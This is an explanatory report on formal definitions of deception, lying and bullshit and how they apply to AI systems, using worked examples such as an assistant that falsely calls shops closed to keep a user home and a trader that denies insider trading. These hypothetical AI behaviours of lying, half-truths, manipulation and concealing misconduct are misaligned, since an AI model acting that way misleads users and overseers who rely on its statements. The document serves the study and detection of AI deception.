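- a lies to b about p: C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p
- a bullshits to b about p: C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

The formula for lying expresses the traditional definition in symbols. The formula for bullshit follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought bullshit was essentially indifference to the truth. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without any view on whether they are a good buy and doesn't mind what the client believes about them. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product wants the customer to believe the praise. For such cases, Sakama and colleagues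 add the condition I_a B_b p and call the result intentional bullshit.

Deceiving also requires an effect on the listener. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, define it without an intention operator:

- a deceives b about p: K_a [a sees to it that] X B_b p ∧ B_a X ¬p

X means "at the next step", as in temporal logic. K_a stands for what a knows given the action it has chosen. Agent a "sees to" a result if its action guarantees that result whatever anyone else does, and the result was not inevitable. In words, a knowingly makes b believe p while believing that p will be false.

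Suppose a user asks an assistant about four shops on a Saturday afternoon. All four are open, but the assistant wants her to stay at home. It tells her that the grocer is closed, but she has just watched a customer go in. It tells her that the pharmacy is closed, although it has no information about the pharmacy. It says truthfully that many bakeries close at noon on Saturdays, and she concludes that the bakery she asked about has closed. It also tells her that the butcher is closed. She doubts what it says about the grocer but believes everything else it suggests, and the assistant knows that she will.

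| Shop | Assistant believes it is | User ends up believing it is closed | Lies | Bullshits | Deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer | open | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pharmacy | neither open nor closed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bakery | open | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Butcher | open | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the user's false beliefs keep her at home, the causal definition classifies the replies about the pharmacy, the bakery and the butcher all as deception. It has no label for the failed lie about the grocer. A developer might care most about that lie because it shows what the assistant was willing to do, even though it caused no harm.

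The two logics classify the pharmacy case differently. Bonnet and colleagues call it persuasion by "smooth-talking" and treat it as weaker than deceiving. Sakama and colleagues count successful intentional bullshit as deception, as Carson would. Sakama and colleagues also sketch a formula for each route to a false belief, using a further operator ⇒ for "has as a consequence". Deceiving by lying, for example, is (a lies to b about p) ⇒ B_b p. A lie fails to deceive if the listener ignores it or if it plays no part in what she believes.

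The remark about bakeries is a palter, which Sakama and colleagues call a half-truth. Their formula requires that the speaker believe the statement, but expect and intend it to lead the listener to a further conclusion that the speaker believes is false. In their example, John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping that she will infer a stable income and marry him, but doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. Bonnet and colleagues write that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth, but their formula still covers the bakery remark because it refers only to the belief produced, not to the words used.

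Nested operators handle a case that the plain formula for lying misses. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover agent, and tells him that the organisation has no informants. The boss intends the agent to believe that the boss believes this, which is written I_a B_b B_a p. He can't intend the agent to believe the statement itself, because the agent is an informant. Sakama and colleagues, following Mahon, accept such a statement as a second kind of lie.

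### True beliefs, side effects and silence

Neither formula for deceiving requires p to be false. If Sartre's prisoner knew his interrogators would believe him, and they did, he deceived them under both formulas, even though his comrade really was in the cemetery. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, so the omission looks like an oversight, which adding "∧ ¬p" would correct.

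The terse assistant says "closed" because the answer is short, knowing that the shop is open and that the user will believe what it tells her. Under Bonnet and colleagues' formula, it deceives her, because knowingly causing a false belief is enough. Definition 6 leaves out this oblique intent. For Sakama and colleagues, the reply isn't a lie, because the assistant does not intend her to believe it. It isn't sincere or bullshit either, because the assistant believes the opposite, so it falls outside all their categories.

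Without an intention operator, however, Bonnet and colleagues' formula applies very widely. Suppose an old sign leads a user to think that a shop is closed, and the assistant knows she is wrong but chats to her about the weather. The assistant could have corrected her, so her mistake was not inevitable, and by choosing the weather it guaranteed that she would still be mistaken at the next step. It has therefore deceived her under the formula. A label that applied whenever an assistant left a known mistake uncorrected would apply constantly.

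Sakama and colleagues avoid this by defining the withholding of information with an intention:

- a withholds p from b: ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p

The chat about the weather meets this condition only if the assistant wants the user to remain unaware that the shop is open. The AI that kept back an unread intelligence report does not meet it, because it has no belief that an attack is coming and so can't withhold that information in this sense. The causal definition does count that AI as a deceiver.

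### Reading the labels from a program

BDI programming languages let a designer write an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans, and the running program stores its current beliefs and intentions as data. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, brought the three notions into languages of this family. For a shop assistant written in such a language, the labelling function for *lied* is a lookup. At each step, it checks whether:

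- the current action is to tell the user p
- the belief store contains "not p"
- the intention store contains "the user believes p"

A model checker can then search all the runs of the program for one that violates G ¬lied. This search doesn't require estimating a utility function or choosing a reference policy, and the label has a value at every step of the trace.

The designer still has to make sure that the stored beliefs and intentions match what the operators mean. Suppose the belief store records that the shop closes at six and that it is now three, but has no entry for "the shop is open". An agent in the logic believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if it says "closed", it lies. The lookup finds no entry either way and returns *bullshitted* instead. Stored intentions can also differ from the operator's meaning. AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, lets an agent drop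 an intention more readily than Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy allows, so an item in its intention store may carry less commitment than the operator implies.

If the logic's rules were applied in full, an agent that communicates a statement would also communicate everything that follows from it. An assistant that lies by saying "the shop is closed" would therefore also communicate "the shop is closed or its owner was born in France". If it knows nothing about the owner, it has no belief about whether this longer statement is true, so it would count as bullshitting. Nearly every lie would trigger the bullshit label unless the labelling function considered only the sentences that the assistant uttered.

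The label *deceived* also depends on the listener's beliefs. If the listener is another program, the checker can read them from that program's store. If the listener is a person, somebody has to model how her beliefs change. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) provides a logic for this, in which a lie is an action that transforms the model of what everyone believes.

Bonnet and colleagues give an example in which a bot tells John, who has back pain, that a drug will remove the pain without making him dependent, although the bot knows that the drug is addictive. From nine premises about what the bot, John and his wife know and do, they prove in their logic that the bot "malevolently" deceives John, meaning that it deceives him and believes that his false belief will be bad for him. This comes close to the label "intended the harm", but it requires only that the bot foresaw the harm. The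 proof applies to any bot that satisfies the premises, but it does not establish that a particular bot satisfies them. That would require showing, among other things, that the bot knows the drug is addictive and knows that John will act on what it suggests.

### A chatbot's dialogue as a test case

*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) applies operators of this kind to a real conversation with a chatbot. The user later received a nine-year sentence over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose. It replied that this was very wise, and when he asked why, it said it knew that he was very well trained.

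Brännström and colleagues treat each remark as an argument that supports or attacks another. "Very wise" supports the man's purpose, his question attacks "very wise", and "very well trained" attacks the question. Each agent has a set of beliefs about the arguments and the links between them, and this set changes during the conversation. A remark is a lie if the speaker disbelieves it, a bluff if the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves it, and truthful if the speaker believes it.

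They also calculate how strongly the man believes in his purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.3. The strength starts at 0.2, rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's praise, falls to 0.4 as he questions it, and returns to 0.8 at the end. They label "very wise" a lie and "very well trained" a bluff, and conclude that the chatbot manipulated him into believing that his plan was wise.

The conclusion depends on beliefs that the researchers supplied. They describe the belief sets as non-observable, and they did not extract the chatbot's set from the model behind it. The same words would have been a bluff if they had left out the chatbot's disbelief in "very wise", or truthful if they had replaced it with belief. The analysis even labels the man's opening remark a lie, because his belief set begins with disbelief in his own purpose, which nothing in the quoted exchange supports.

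Their conditions for manipulation are also loose. An agent "intends" the listener to believe something if it expects that she will, so any change of mind it foresees counts as intended. An argument counts as concealed if it affects the conclusion only indirectly, for instance by answering an objection. Suppose an honest assistant tells a user that the shop is open. She objects that today is a public holiday, and it replies, correctly, that the holiday is tomorrow. She changes her mind, as the assistant expected, and the reply affected her conclusion only by answering her objection. All three conditions (belief change, intent and concealment) hold, so this counts as manipulation, even though everything the assistant said was true and the user is better informed than before.

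### Systems that store no beliefs

A language model has no belief store for a labelling function to read. Its designers did not write into its code that it believes the shop is open or intends to keep the user at home. The logics offer little guidance on what to look for instead. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge in a note that possible-world semantics analyses knowledge, belief, desire and intention in the same way. An agent intends p if p is true in every world on one list, and believes p if p is true in every world on another. The axioms place slightly different constraints on the lists, but they don't specify what makes one of them a list of intentions.

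A developer could supply the missing items by wrapping the language model in a BDI program that makes it record its beliefs and its plan before it answers. The developer could then compute the labels from that record. But the record might not influence the answer. For example, the model might write "help the user find an open shop" and then tell her that an open shop is closed. To test for this, the developer could edit the plan and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the stored plan is not the model's reason for acting, and a checker that relies on the plan will miss the model's lies.

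The other option is a translation layer, a second system that turns the model's internal activity into formulas such as B_a "the shop is open". The probes that Arghal and colleagues trained to recover a model's position in a grid are a rudimentary example for belief. To build a translator, a developer first needs a test of when the model believes or intends something, to check the translator's output against. The logics don't provide that test, but the behavioural and causal definitions might. A developer could say the model intends an outcome when it passes the test in Definition 6, and then use the logical formulas to distinguish a lie from a half-truth.

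The axioms could at least expose a bad translation. If the translator reports that the model believes the shop is open when the user first asks, and believes it is closed when she rewords the question a moment later, no single list of worlds fits both reports, so either the translator is wrong or the model has no settled belief about the shop. The developer would have to find out which before deciding whether the answer "closed" was a lie or bullshit.

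## Defining deception without intention

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another species, lure its males in and eat them. A firefly keeps no record of its intentions and may not have any, so a biologist who wants to call this deception has the same difficulty as a developer with a language model. Many biologists therefore define deception by a signal's effect on the receiver and its benefit to the sender. Several AI research groups have adopted versions of this definition, which is usually called functional deception.

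### Signals that mislead and pay

Brian Skyrms gave an influential formal definition in his book *Signals* (2010). He uses sender-receiver games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an action that affects them both. According to Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if it misleads the receiver, and the sender gains and the receiver loses relative to what each would have got if the receiver had known the true state. Skyrms also requires that this happen systematically.

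Whether a signal misleads depends on how it changes the probabilities of the possible states:

- information in signal M about state S = log₂ P(S | M) − log₂ P(S)

P(S) is the probability of state S before the signal M, and P(S | M) is its probability given the signal. The signal misleads if P(S | M) is lower than P(S) for the true state or higher than P(S) for a false one. The probabilities come from the sender's policy, so the definition applies even to signals between bacteria.

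Suppose the shop assistant always says "closed" when the shop is closed, and also says it half the time when the shop is open. The shop is open with probability 0.4, so the user hears "closed" with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Given that message, the probability that the shop is open is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The signal carries log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.4 = −0.68 bits about the state "open". The assistant deceives the user when it says "closed" and the shop is open. She stays in and gets 0, where she would have got 1 had she known the truth, and the assistant gets 1 instead of 0.

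If the assistant says "closed" every time, it no longer counts as deceptive, because the message carries no information and the probability that the shop is open stays at 0.4. Fallis and Lewis point out that a signal sent in every state is uninformative rather than misleading. An assistant that says "closed" on 99% of open days therefore deceives the user on those days, but one that says it on every open day never deceives her, even though she still stays at home.

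The fireflies raise the same problem. When the mimicry began, the flash made males expect a mate. Now that predators regularly produce it too, the flash indicates only that either a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accepted that the flash no longer deceives, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they offer a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

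These results depend on whose probabilities one uses. The figure of 0.4 applies to a user who has learned that the assistant's answer never varies. A new user who believes "closed" would go from 0.4 to 0. Gregory McWhirter's rival definition, which Fallis and Lewis discuss, fits the new user better. He assumes that receivers know only how senders behave on average, and he looks for a sender that departs from that average and gains by it. If most assistants are truthful, one that always says "closed" misuses the word whenever the shop is open. But if every assistant lied at the same rate, none would depart from the average, and there would be no deception under his definition.

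### Telling half the truth

Skyrms's main example has three equally likely states. Fallis and Lewis retell it with an animal species in which females signal their type and males then choose where to mate. Each cell gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
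| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. The shared signal leads males to the beach. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, she gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. The same holds for terrestrial females, with the types reversed. Neither side can do better by changing its own policy. Skyrms concluded from a variant of this game that universal deception, which Kant had thought impossible, can be stable.

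Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, replies that these females say less than they know. The shared signal means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. He suggests measuring a signal's distance from the truth as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. By that measure, the shared signal moves the male from 1.58 bits to 1 bit away from the truth. Fallis and Lewis make the same point with a ball hidden under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability of each remaining cup, including the wrong one, but nobody would call that misleading.

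They conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. This correction matters for any assistant that gives partial answers. If only one of three shops is open and the assistant truthfully rules out one of the closed ones, Skyrms's formula counts the reply as misleading, but the corrected test does not.

In Godfrey-Smith's own account, a use of a signal is deceptive if it exploits a response that other uses maintain, and if the response would disappear were such exploitation common. Vervet monkeys respond to alarm calls because most calls warn of real predators, and they would stop responding if false alarms became common. A male that gives a false alarm to keep a rival away is therefore deceptive. By this test, however, the shop assistant's lie is not deceptive. The shop is more likely to be closed than open, so the user's best response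 to "closed" is to stay in however often the assistant lies, and more lying would not undermine the signal.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different objection, that fair arrangements can contain deceptive signals. He describes a policy in the mating game that is halfway between the best outcome for females and the best for males. Under this policy, 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones send a signal that leads to the beach. Males' average payoff is 9.3, compared with 6.7 with no signals and 10 with full disclosure. But when an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the probability of her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and she gains at the male's expense. The signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition, and Martínez finds that it also fails the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis favour. He is willing to call it deception but not manipulation, because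 the policy as a whole balances the two sides' interests. A label applied to one message at a time would not capture that balance.

### Gains that are accidents

In definitions of deception that don't require intention, the sender's gain is supposed to explain why the misleading signal is not an accident, since evolution or learning reinforces signals that benefit the sender. Fallis and Lewis show that a signal can benefit the sender, by Skyrms's standard, even when that benefit doesn't explain the signal in this way.

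In their counterexample, two states are equally likely, and a signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. The signal earns the sender 4, where full disclosure would have earned 0, and leaves the receiver with 0 instead of 10, so it meets Skyrms's conditions. But the sender has another signal, which misleads nobody and would have earned 12. The misleading signal earns less than the 4.5 average for signals the sender sends in that state, so a learning process that favours above-average signals would gradually eliminate it.

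Even when whole policies are compared, whether the sender benefits from its misleading policy depends on which alternative is used for comparison. The misleading policy earns the sender 8.3 on average, which is more than the 6 it would earn by telling the receiver everything but less than the 12 it would earn by telling the receiver nothing. Under Definition 6, whether the shop assistant had an intention depended on the same choice.

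### Versions for AI systems

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs "to accomplish some outcome other than the truth". They apply this definition to manipulation, flattery and systems that cheat safety tests. Their treatment does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own, as Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, even though the phrase "to accomplish" suggests a purpose. He thinks the definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model gave a false answer.

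Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, offer a more formal version, based on the theory of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, whether direct or indirect
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief
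3. the belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief, even if it happens to be true

The last condition drops intention but keeps belief. It also doesn't depend on what is actually true, so Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally told his interrogators the truth, would count as deceiving them. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues describe deception as inducing *false* beliefs, which would exclude him.

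By themselves, the three conditions can also apply to an honest assistant. Suppose it truthfully says that the shop is open, but the user distrusts it, concludes that the shop is closed and stays in. The assistant happens to get a reward when she stays in. The user's belief differs from the assistant's, she acts rationally on it, and the assistant gains. The commentary around the definition excludes this case by requiring the signal to induce false beliefs systematically. Chen and colleagues list three marks of a strategic signal: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, it recurs in similar contexts, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do. They use these marks to distinguish deception from fabricated references that happen to impress a user, and from bullshit, where any gain is incidental.

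Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, define lying rather than deception. A language model lies if it outputs a false statement "when incentivised to", despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense. In practice, they count a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right answer under ordinary question-answering prompts, and as a hallucination if it gets the answer wrong under those prompts too. The test needs no information about the listener, since a lie need not succeed, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone was meant to believe the statement. If a teacher asks for a plausible wrong answer to put in a quiz, a model that supplies one therefore meets the definition, at least if the definition is applied outside the experiments it was written for.

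The 2023 preprint of *How to Catch an AI Liar* gave the same definition without the words "when incentivised to". Adding those words brings the definition closer to the ordinary meaning of lying, but a checker then also has to know what the model's incentives were.

### An honest mistake and a coin-flip trader

Suppose an assistant faithfully reports a shop's listed opening hours, which are right nine times out of ten, and is rewarded whenever the user stays home. One day the shop is open but the listing shows it as closed. The assistant says "closed", which lowers the probability of "open" from 0.4 to about 0.07, and the user stays home. The assistant gains and the user loses, so Skyrms's definition counts this as deception if the error is systematic, as it would be if the listing were wrong every public holiday. Chen and colleagues' definition does not count it as deception, because the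 assistant also believes the shop is closed and so fails their third condition. The test for lying does not count it as a lie, because the assistant would give the same wrong answer to any neutral question.

Fallis and Lewis would look for a process that reinforces the mistake. If training rewards the assistant whenever users stay in, it may learn to rely on the listings that err towards "closed". Its error would then gradually become functional deception, without the assistant ever forming an intention. That seems a fair description of how a trained system could come to mislead people, and it is an advantage over definitions that require an intention.

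Shkolnikov's thought experiment tests the opposite fault. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and doesn't admit it. A method based only on outcomes would label those runs deceitful, even though the system doesn't choose the false report for its effect on anyone. If each coin is biased to favour misconduct nine times out of ten, the pattern appears in 81% of runs, but the report is still independent of the trade.

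Skyrms's formula does not classify this trader as deceptive, because the coins are independent and so a denial does not change the probability of a trade. Chen and colleagues' three conditions hold if the manager believes the denial and lets the system keep its gains, provided that the system's record of the trade counts as a belief. Their first mark of strategy does not hold, however, because the system denies trading just as often when it has no trade to hide.

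| Case | Deceptive for Skyrms | Meets Chen and colleagues' three conditions | A lie for Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report of a wrong listing, which pays | Yes, if systematic | No | No |
| Coin-flip trader denies a trade and the manager believes it | No | Yes | No |
| Informed assistant always says "closed", and a trusting user believes it | No | Yes | Only if neutral prompts bring out "open" |

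Shkolnikov suggests comparing two falsehoods: denying a real trade, which protects the system's gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. If the system favours the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the profit matters. The comparison has to use rates rather than totals. With the biased coins, false denials make up 81% of runs and false admissions only 1%. That gap looks like evidence that the profit matters, but the system denies trading 90% of the time whether or not it traded.

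Shkolnikov also asks where the strategy came from. A person who reads out a misleading script, like the scripted shop assistant, may deceive the listener, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. This matters a great deal to anyone deciding whom to blame, but it makes little difference for a label that protects users, since the listener is misled either way.

### What counts as a benefit to a machine

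Applying a label based on functional deception requires knowing the facts, the receiver's belief and the sender's gain. For fireflies, the gain is the easiest of these to determine, because a meal helps a female reproduce and biologists can measure this without knowing anything about her mind. They can also include help to her relatives, who share her genes.

A language model has no offspring, so somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to it. The benefit could be the reward it received in training, success at the goal in its prompt, or its developer's revenue. Chen and colleagues give continued usage and positive evaluations as examples. Continued usage mostly benefits the developer, and if it counts, almost any falsehood that pleases customers could be deception. If only training reward counts, a model that has finished training no longer gains anything from misleading people, even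 if it learned to do so because training rewarded it. An observer who picks one of these benefits is choosing a utility function for the system, which Definition 6 also requires. The functional definitions therefore still assume a goal, even though they don't depend on the agent's reasons.

Like definitions of direct intent, those of Skyrms and of Chen and colleagues miss carelessness about the truth. Both require the sender to benefit from what the receiver does. The terse assistant says "closed" because the answer is short, and it gains nothing when the user stays in, so neither definition counts its reply as deceptive. A developer who wants to prohibit such carelessness would also have to drop the benefit condition, and the label would then cover misleading statements of every kind.

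### Legal standards that avoid intent

Lawyers face the same choice when an AI system causes harm. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions, so rules that depend on intention could let the people who use the programs escape liability. They propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI systems to objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care. The objection that ended the objective test in English murder cases has less force here, because a company can owe compensation for carelessness without being convicted of murder.

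Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, keep intention in the inquiry but would let courts use an observable proxy for it. A system's goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it launches other programs that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the programs, and the user asked for nothing unlawful. Mukherjee and Chang would use the proxies to trace responsibility to the system's developers, deployers and users. The proxy for intent has a known weakness, because measures of goal-directedness gave Bob the same score for destroying Alice's car as for collecting his insurance.

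Article 5 of the EU AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore need not prove that anybody aimed at the distortion, although the techniques must still be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The article also requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so it calls for a comparison with some alternative, as most of the formal definitions do.

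Standards based on effects are easier to check, because an investigator can survey users and compare their beliefs with the facts. They also let a developer act before determining the model's goals. However, they apply the same label to an unnoticed error in a listing, a company that ignored complaints about the error, and a company that trained its assistant to keep customers at home. The first calls for a correction, the second for a negligence penalty, and the third for something more severe.

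This drawback also affects the specification. The honest assistant with the imperfect listing will break a rule against ever profitably misleading a user, since it wrongly says "closed" in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of runs. A developer could permit a small percentage of such cases instead, but an informed assistant that lies on one open day in ten would also mislead the user in 4% of runs. The two assistants differ only in the mistakes that don't benefit them, since the honest one also sends the user out to a closed shop in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of runs and the liar never does.

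## What an observer must know to apply the definitions

On a day when the shop is open, the honest assistant with the imperfect listing and the informed liar can leave the same trace. An observer who watches many runs can tell them apart, because only the honest one ever sends the user to a closed shop. Other cases need stronger evidence than that. From weakest to strongest, an observer might have:

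- one trace
- the agent's whole policy, or what it does in every situation it ordinarily meets
- the policy's response to interventions, or what the agent would do if somebody changed its environment
- the agent's own model of the world and its goals

To apply Definition 6, an observer must know the agent's model and goals, which are the hardest things to obtain. The policy alone is not enough, however long the observer watches the agent. The agent's responses to interventions can be enough, but only if the agent meets strong conditions.

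### Two signallers with the same policy

In the war game, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type. Suppose we replace it with a signaller that earns 1 for defending, whatever its type, and is indifferent to attacks. This new signaller also always defends. A signaller that defends is still strong nine times out of ten, so the target keeps its policy. The two games produce the same traces with the same probabilities.

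The table compares the signallers, using the honest policy (defend when strong, retreat when weak) as the reference. The second signaller is this report's own example, as are the worked figures in the rest of this section unless the text names a source.

| Policy | Original signaller | Signaller that earns only for defending |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 1 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when weak | 3.0 | 0.9 |

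The guarantee makes honesty the better policy for the original signaller, so by Definition 6 that signaller intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak. The guarantee does not benefit the replacement signaller, so the replacement has no intention regarding the target's decision. The remaining conditions for deception hold in both games whenever the signaller is weak. The original signaller therefore deceives the target one time in ten, and the replacement never does.

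This proves that a trace is not enough to identify deception. A labelling function that takes only the trace as input must give identical traces the same label. When the signaller is weak, the correct label is *deceived* in one game but not in the other, so the function mislabels one of them. Reading the whole policy or comparing any number of runs doesn't help, because the policies are also the same. The intention quotient has the same limitation, since an investigator computes it from the policy and the environment. For preventing an attack, the quotient is 1 for both signallers, with a scope of 1.

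Agents with identical policies can also have different beliefs. Suppose two users both go out when the assistant says the shop is "open" and stay in when it says "closed". One wants bread and relies on the assistant to tell her whether the shop is open. The other earns a bonus for following the assistant's advice, and would stay in even if she could see people walking into the shop. By the behavioural definition, only the first believes that the shop is closed when she hears "closed". To discover this difference, an observer would have to let each user see the shop and then watch whether she follows the advice.

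### The same goal but different models

The two signallers differ in their goals, but even an observer who knows an agent's goal cannot always work out its causal model from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that agents with the same goal and different causal models can act alike until their environment changes.

In one example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B. It knows exactly how patients fare on each one, and it knows that blood pressure affects the result. Two causal models fit everything it has seen. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the same level. Under one model, treatment B now succeeds 80% of the time and A 20%, while under the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. The system will choose whichever treatment its own model predicts will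 work better, but an observer can't tell from its past decisions which model it uses.

Bellot and colleagues measure how much an observer can still conclude. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility in the agent's own model, which here lies between −1 and 1. If the lowest gap consistent with the agent's behaviour is above 0, the observer can rule out the worse decision. In the medical example, the lowest gap is −0.4 for B over A and −0.8 for A over B, so the observer can rule out neither. The range of possible gaps narrows if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour.

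Even these results assume that the observer sees the agent's actual utility. The agent may instead have learned a goal that only correlates with the one the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how closely the two goals agree, the observer can't make any prediction. In the medical example, if a good measured result has at least a 90% chance of also being good by the system's own standard, the lowest gaps fall to −0.64 and −0.82.

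An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone how much harm an agent expects to cause, which matters for oblique intent. Suppose an agent chooses a treatment that works for 70% of patients over one that works for 60%. In one model that fits these rates, everyone who would have recovered on the rejected treatment also recovers on the chosen one. In another, 30% of patients would have recovered on the rejected treatment but don't recover on the chosen one. An observer who knows only the success rates can't tell which model the agent believes. Bellot and colleagues state a theorem with bounds on this kind of harm, but the printed formula must be wrong, since it gives a minimum harm of 1 when both treatments always succeed.

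An observer can seldom infer from an agent's ordinary behaviour what it would do after an intervention, so the observer usually has to intervene and watch.

### Policy oracles and behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues turn this into a second definition of intention. They start from *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The shop assistant that aims to keep the user at home is an agent in this sense, because it would say something else if she began to go out on hearing "closed". The scripted assistant would keep giving the same reply.

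A *policy oracle* represents such a system as a map from each intervention on the environment to the policy that the agent would then adopt. Let Γ be the oracle, M the ordinary environment and π = Γ(M) the agent's ordinary policy. Under Definition 13 in Ward and colleagues' paper, the agent *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome in a setting if there is a set of variables Y that includes the outcome's variable, with chosen settings that include the current one, such that:

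- Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M; Y as under π, in the chosen settings)
- no smaller set of variables or settings makes the policy change

The observer guarantees what the agent's policy would have achieved and checks whether the agent now does something else. The definition contains no utilities. If an observer guarantees that the target will not attack a weak signaller, the original signaller switches to the honest policy, which is now worth 3.0, compared with 2.9 for its old policy. The signaller that gets utility only for defending keeps its policy. The observer can therefore tell the two apart without knowing their utilities.

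Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with Definition 6 if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility after every intervention, and it must choose its actual policy over an alternative only when the actual policy is strictly better.

Suppose first that a guarantee makes the agent switch from π to another policy, π̂, but that the agent has no intention by Definition 6. Then π is worth more than π̂ is with the guarantee in place. Guaranteeing what π already achieves does not change the value of π, so π is still better than π̂ in the changed environment. A robustly optimal agent would not have switched, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

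In the other direction, suppose the agent has the intention by Definition 6. Then, with the guarantee in place, π̂ is worth at least as much as π. If π̂ is worth more, robust optimality alone implies that the agent abandons π. If the two are worth the same, optimality permits either, so the proof needs the second condition to establish that the agent switches.

Such ties are common. If someone guarantees that the user will stay in when the shop is open, telling the truth earns the shop assistant exactly as much as always saying "closed". An assistant that breaks ties in favour of the truth will then tell the truth and pass the test. But if it sticks to its old habit of saying "closed", the observer will wrongly conclude that it never meant to keep the user in. Before applying the test, the observer would therefore want to know how the agent breaks ties.

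The theorem also seems to need a condition that Ward and colleagues do not state. Definition 6 compares the agent's policy with a reference set, but the oracle can switch to any policy. The philanthropist Daniel, for example, intends to support both schools and clinics when the reference set contains only doing nothing. If an observer guarantees support for the schools, he switches to the rival programme. That guarantee alone changes his policy, so the clinics belong to no smallest set and he does not behaviourally intend to support them. Excluding such cases would require a reference set containing every policy the agent might adopt after a guarantee, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rejected that choice because of the Daniel example.

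Finally, the theorem uses one causal model for both definitions. An observer intervenes on the real environment, while Definition 6 refers to the environment as the agent sees it. If somebody locks the user's front door without telling the assistant, the assistant will still say "closed" to keep her in. It fails to adapt because it doesn't know about the door, so the failure isn't evidence about its intentions.

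### The CoinRun agents

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, normally at the right end, while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Two 2022 papers, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and colleagues) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues), describe agents that learned to play it. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, an agent trained only with the coin at the right end ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in many places went after the coin wherever it was.

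On ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and get the coin, so an observer has the same difficulty as with the two signallers. Ward and colleagues use the behavioural test to tell them apart. The first agent still heads for the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent takes the coin and no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

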